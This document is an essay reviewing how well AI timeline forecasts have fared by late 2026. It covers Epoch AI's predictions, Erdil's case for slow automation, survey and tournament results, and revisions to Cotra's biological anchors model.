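Erdil and Barnett (2025) discussed the disagreement within Epoch AI's team and compared their own expectations in the Epoch AI podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published a month later, gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and notes that many others at Epoch AI expected this much sooner.

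| Prediction | Made | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach: 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2023 | Open |
| Erdil: 50% chance by 2063 that AI can do 99% of remote jobs | November 2023 | Open |
| Erdil: 50% chance of US growth above 5% by 2055–2060 | March 2025 | Open |
| Erdil: full automation of remote work, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045 | April 2025 | Open |
| Erdil: 10% chance by 2035 of tenfold faster algorithmic progress for a few months, while compute no more than doubles | April 2025 | Open, and hard to settle without laboratories' data |
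| *AI in 2030*: trends in compute, power and data continue to 2030 | 2025 | Open |

None of these has come due yet. Epoch AI's predictions with earlier dates were mostly about the inputs to AI development or the number of models developers would build. Its 2022 forecast that developers would probably run out of high-quality training text before 2026 did not come true. Its projection of how many models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 comes due in a few weeks. Epoch AI never offered GATE's growth figures as forecasts.

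### Erdil's case for slow automation

Erdil's 2025 essay is the most useful of these to examine now because he explained which trends he relied on. He argued that no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so he used revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled that up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and got $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

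He expected growth to slow long before then. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s, but it grew about a tenth as fast after the dot-com boom. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years without the slowdown.

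A separate calculation gave him a similar date. He estimated that within 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy enough chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP/s, roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. He thought AI would need about as much computation as people to do their work, at least at first, because its speed advantage shrinks on harder tasks. Computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research.

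He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much without more chips and real-world data. He called these arguments "not very strong", so he left a 10% chance of a sudden acceleration.

So far revenue has not slowed. The combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion by July 2026, almost four doublings in 19 months. Erdil had written that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and it has started well ahead of that pace. But his projection was for Nvidia's revenue, which started from a much higher level, and the dot-com boom also lasted for years before it ended.

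He also saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in revenue per chip before AI had automated much of the economy. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion, or about $2,000 for each of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. If that stock grew steadily at 2.6 times a year, it reached about 24 million by July 2026, when the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone came to $4,100 per H100-equivalent. By this rough measure, revenue per chip doubled in about half a year. Many of those chips serve other companies, so the increase is better evidence than the dollar amounts.

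These results count against the reasons Erdil gave, but not yet against the date he forecast. A later review of the 2023 dialogue found that progress had been substantially faster than in the world Erdil had described as typical, and that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive. The reviewer was not neutral, since their own timelines were shorter than Cotra's. Within a year and a half, Erdil had also shortened his forecast from 40 years for nearly all remote jobs to 20 years for all of them.

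His essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Epoch AI says the newsletter's posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily its own, so it would be unfair to score the essay as Epoch AI's forecast.

### What others expected for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts are easier to judge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most worked in AI or followed it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

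| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
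| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good one-year forecast does not show whose long-range date is right. Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still have long-range dates decades apart, because Erdil thinks the scores are a poor guide to automation.

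Over a longer period, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

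Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's June corrections to the benchmark may explain part of the final jump, but they don't explain all of the forecast's error, because AI had passed 32% before June.

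Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also too low. He predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% a year early. He did better on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected three, which AI reached in April.

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. If a model improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

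Forecasters anticipated even less of the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as famous as those in the survey question by the end of 2027.

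His headline is too sweeping in some respects. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on total employment or economic output. The AI Digest's respondents also predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

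Some forecasters have also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

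### The 2022 tournament

The XPT shows the same bias over a longer period, because its 169 participants made their forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Three were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's main comparison on AI combines these three with the Olympiad question. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

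The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament they were about as accurate as the experts. Both groups were too optimistic about technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air and making hydrogen with renewable power, so they did not underestimate every new technology.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, extending a trend requires good data on it, which is what Epoch AI mostly produces.

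The tournament's forecasts for powerful AI are still unresolved. Participants forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview coding problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

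The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar found that, by Epoch AI's estimates, a run had already cost more than that by mid-2023. The superforecasters' spending forecasts were among the inputs that moved the biological anchors median to about 2090, so that date deserves little weight. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* likewise mostly set the tournament's spending forecasts aside.

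Participants who did better on the resolved questions and those who did worse did not differ noticeably in their views about the risk of human extinction. The institute therefore could not use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term warnings to believe. More of its questions will resolve in 2030.

### Biological anchors after six years

Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 is not yet wrong, but some of her model's inputs have proved less accurate than others. Astral Codex Ten used Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data to find where the model went wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of 600-fold and 140,000-fold.

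The forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute, but they omitted the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled efficiency each year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the forecasts and what happened. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

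Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch AI's founders, had warned that algorithms would probably improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she used single values for such inputs. If she had used a range for each, the model would have shown more uncertainty and given early dates a higher probability.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this account is too favorable to the model. It says that Cotra's central task was to estimate how much compute transformative AI requires, and that she got this seriously wrong. A chain of five rough guesses, each off by a factor of two, usually ends up wrong by a factor of less than five, because some of the errors cancel. But the method fails if any one guess has no connection to reality, and the critic thinks the anchor based on nematode brains is such a guess. The critic also thinks that much of the recent speed-up came from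 letting models compute for longer when answering, which a model of training compute could not capture.

Astral Codex Ten had answered part of this by noting that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so using only the human brain as an anchor barely changes the result. Neither side can yet check the requirement, since nobody has built transformative AI. For the same reason, the revised date of 2030 does not count as a success for the model, although it matches what many people now expect.

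By 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040. In the 2023 dialogue, she attributed her largest adjustment to a change of view about how developers would build such AI, rather than to better measurements. She had come to expect that language models trained on short tasks, plus some tinkering, would probably be enough.

She has done well on shorter-term forecasts. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, although she predicted revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 169, in line with the trend of about 15 points a year. The record reached 174 in November. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion. OpenAI and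 Anthropic together had nearly reached that figure by July.

Cotra also named ten tasks that AI might master in 2026, giving five an 80% chance each and the other five a 20% chance each. She checked them in August, with help from AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

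### Better forecasts or better inputs

There is fairly good evidence that Epoch AI improved the inputs to forecasts. Davidson's model gives a date 13 years earlier when it uses Epoch's data, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is faster. Even if 2030 proves wrong, the old growth rate was clearly too low.

The revenue question in the 2025 survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly half the gap to the actual revenue of $30.4 billion on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI now tracks these revenues, and Todd used its data to score the forecasts for 2026.

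There is almost no evidence that Epoch AI forecasts better than a lone analyst. The closest thing to a direct comparison is from 2023, when Cotra and Erdil answered the same question on the same day. Cotra said 13 years and Erdil said 40. Events since then look more like her forecast, even though he had closer access to Epoch AI's data and had helped produce it. But the question is still open, and Erdil was an outlier among his colleagues.

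Comparing Epoch AI's models with Cotra's 2020 report is no fairer, because Epoch AI had three more years of progress to learn from when it released the Direct Approach. Cotra has also served on Epoch AI's board and uses its index in her forecasts, so her recent successes are partly evidence that its data is useful. Neither the review of the 2025 survey nor the review of the XPT gives a group score for Epoch AI's staff.

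A fair test would have Epoch AI's staff and outside forecasters answer the same large set of questions on the same day, with equal access to Epoch AI's data. If one group's Brier score were better by 0.05 on average, and the difference varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about 144 independent questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. The standard error after n questions is 0.3 ÷ √n. The XPT had settled 38 questions after three years, only some of them about AI.
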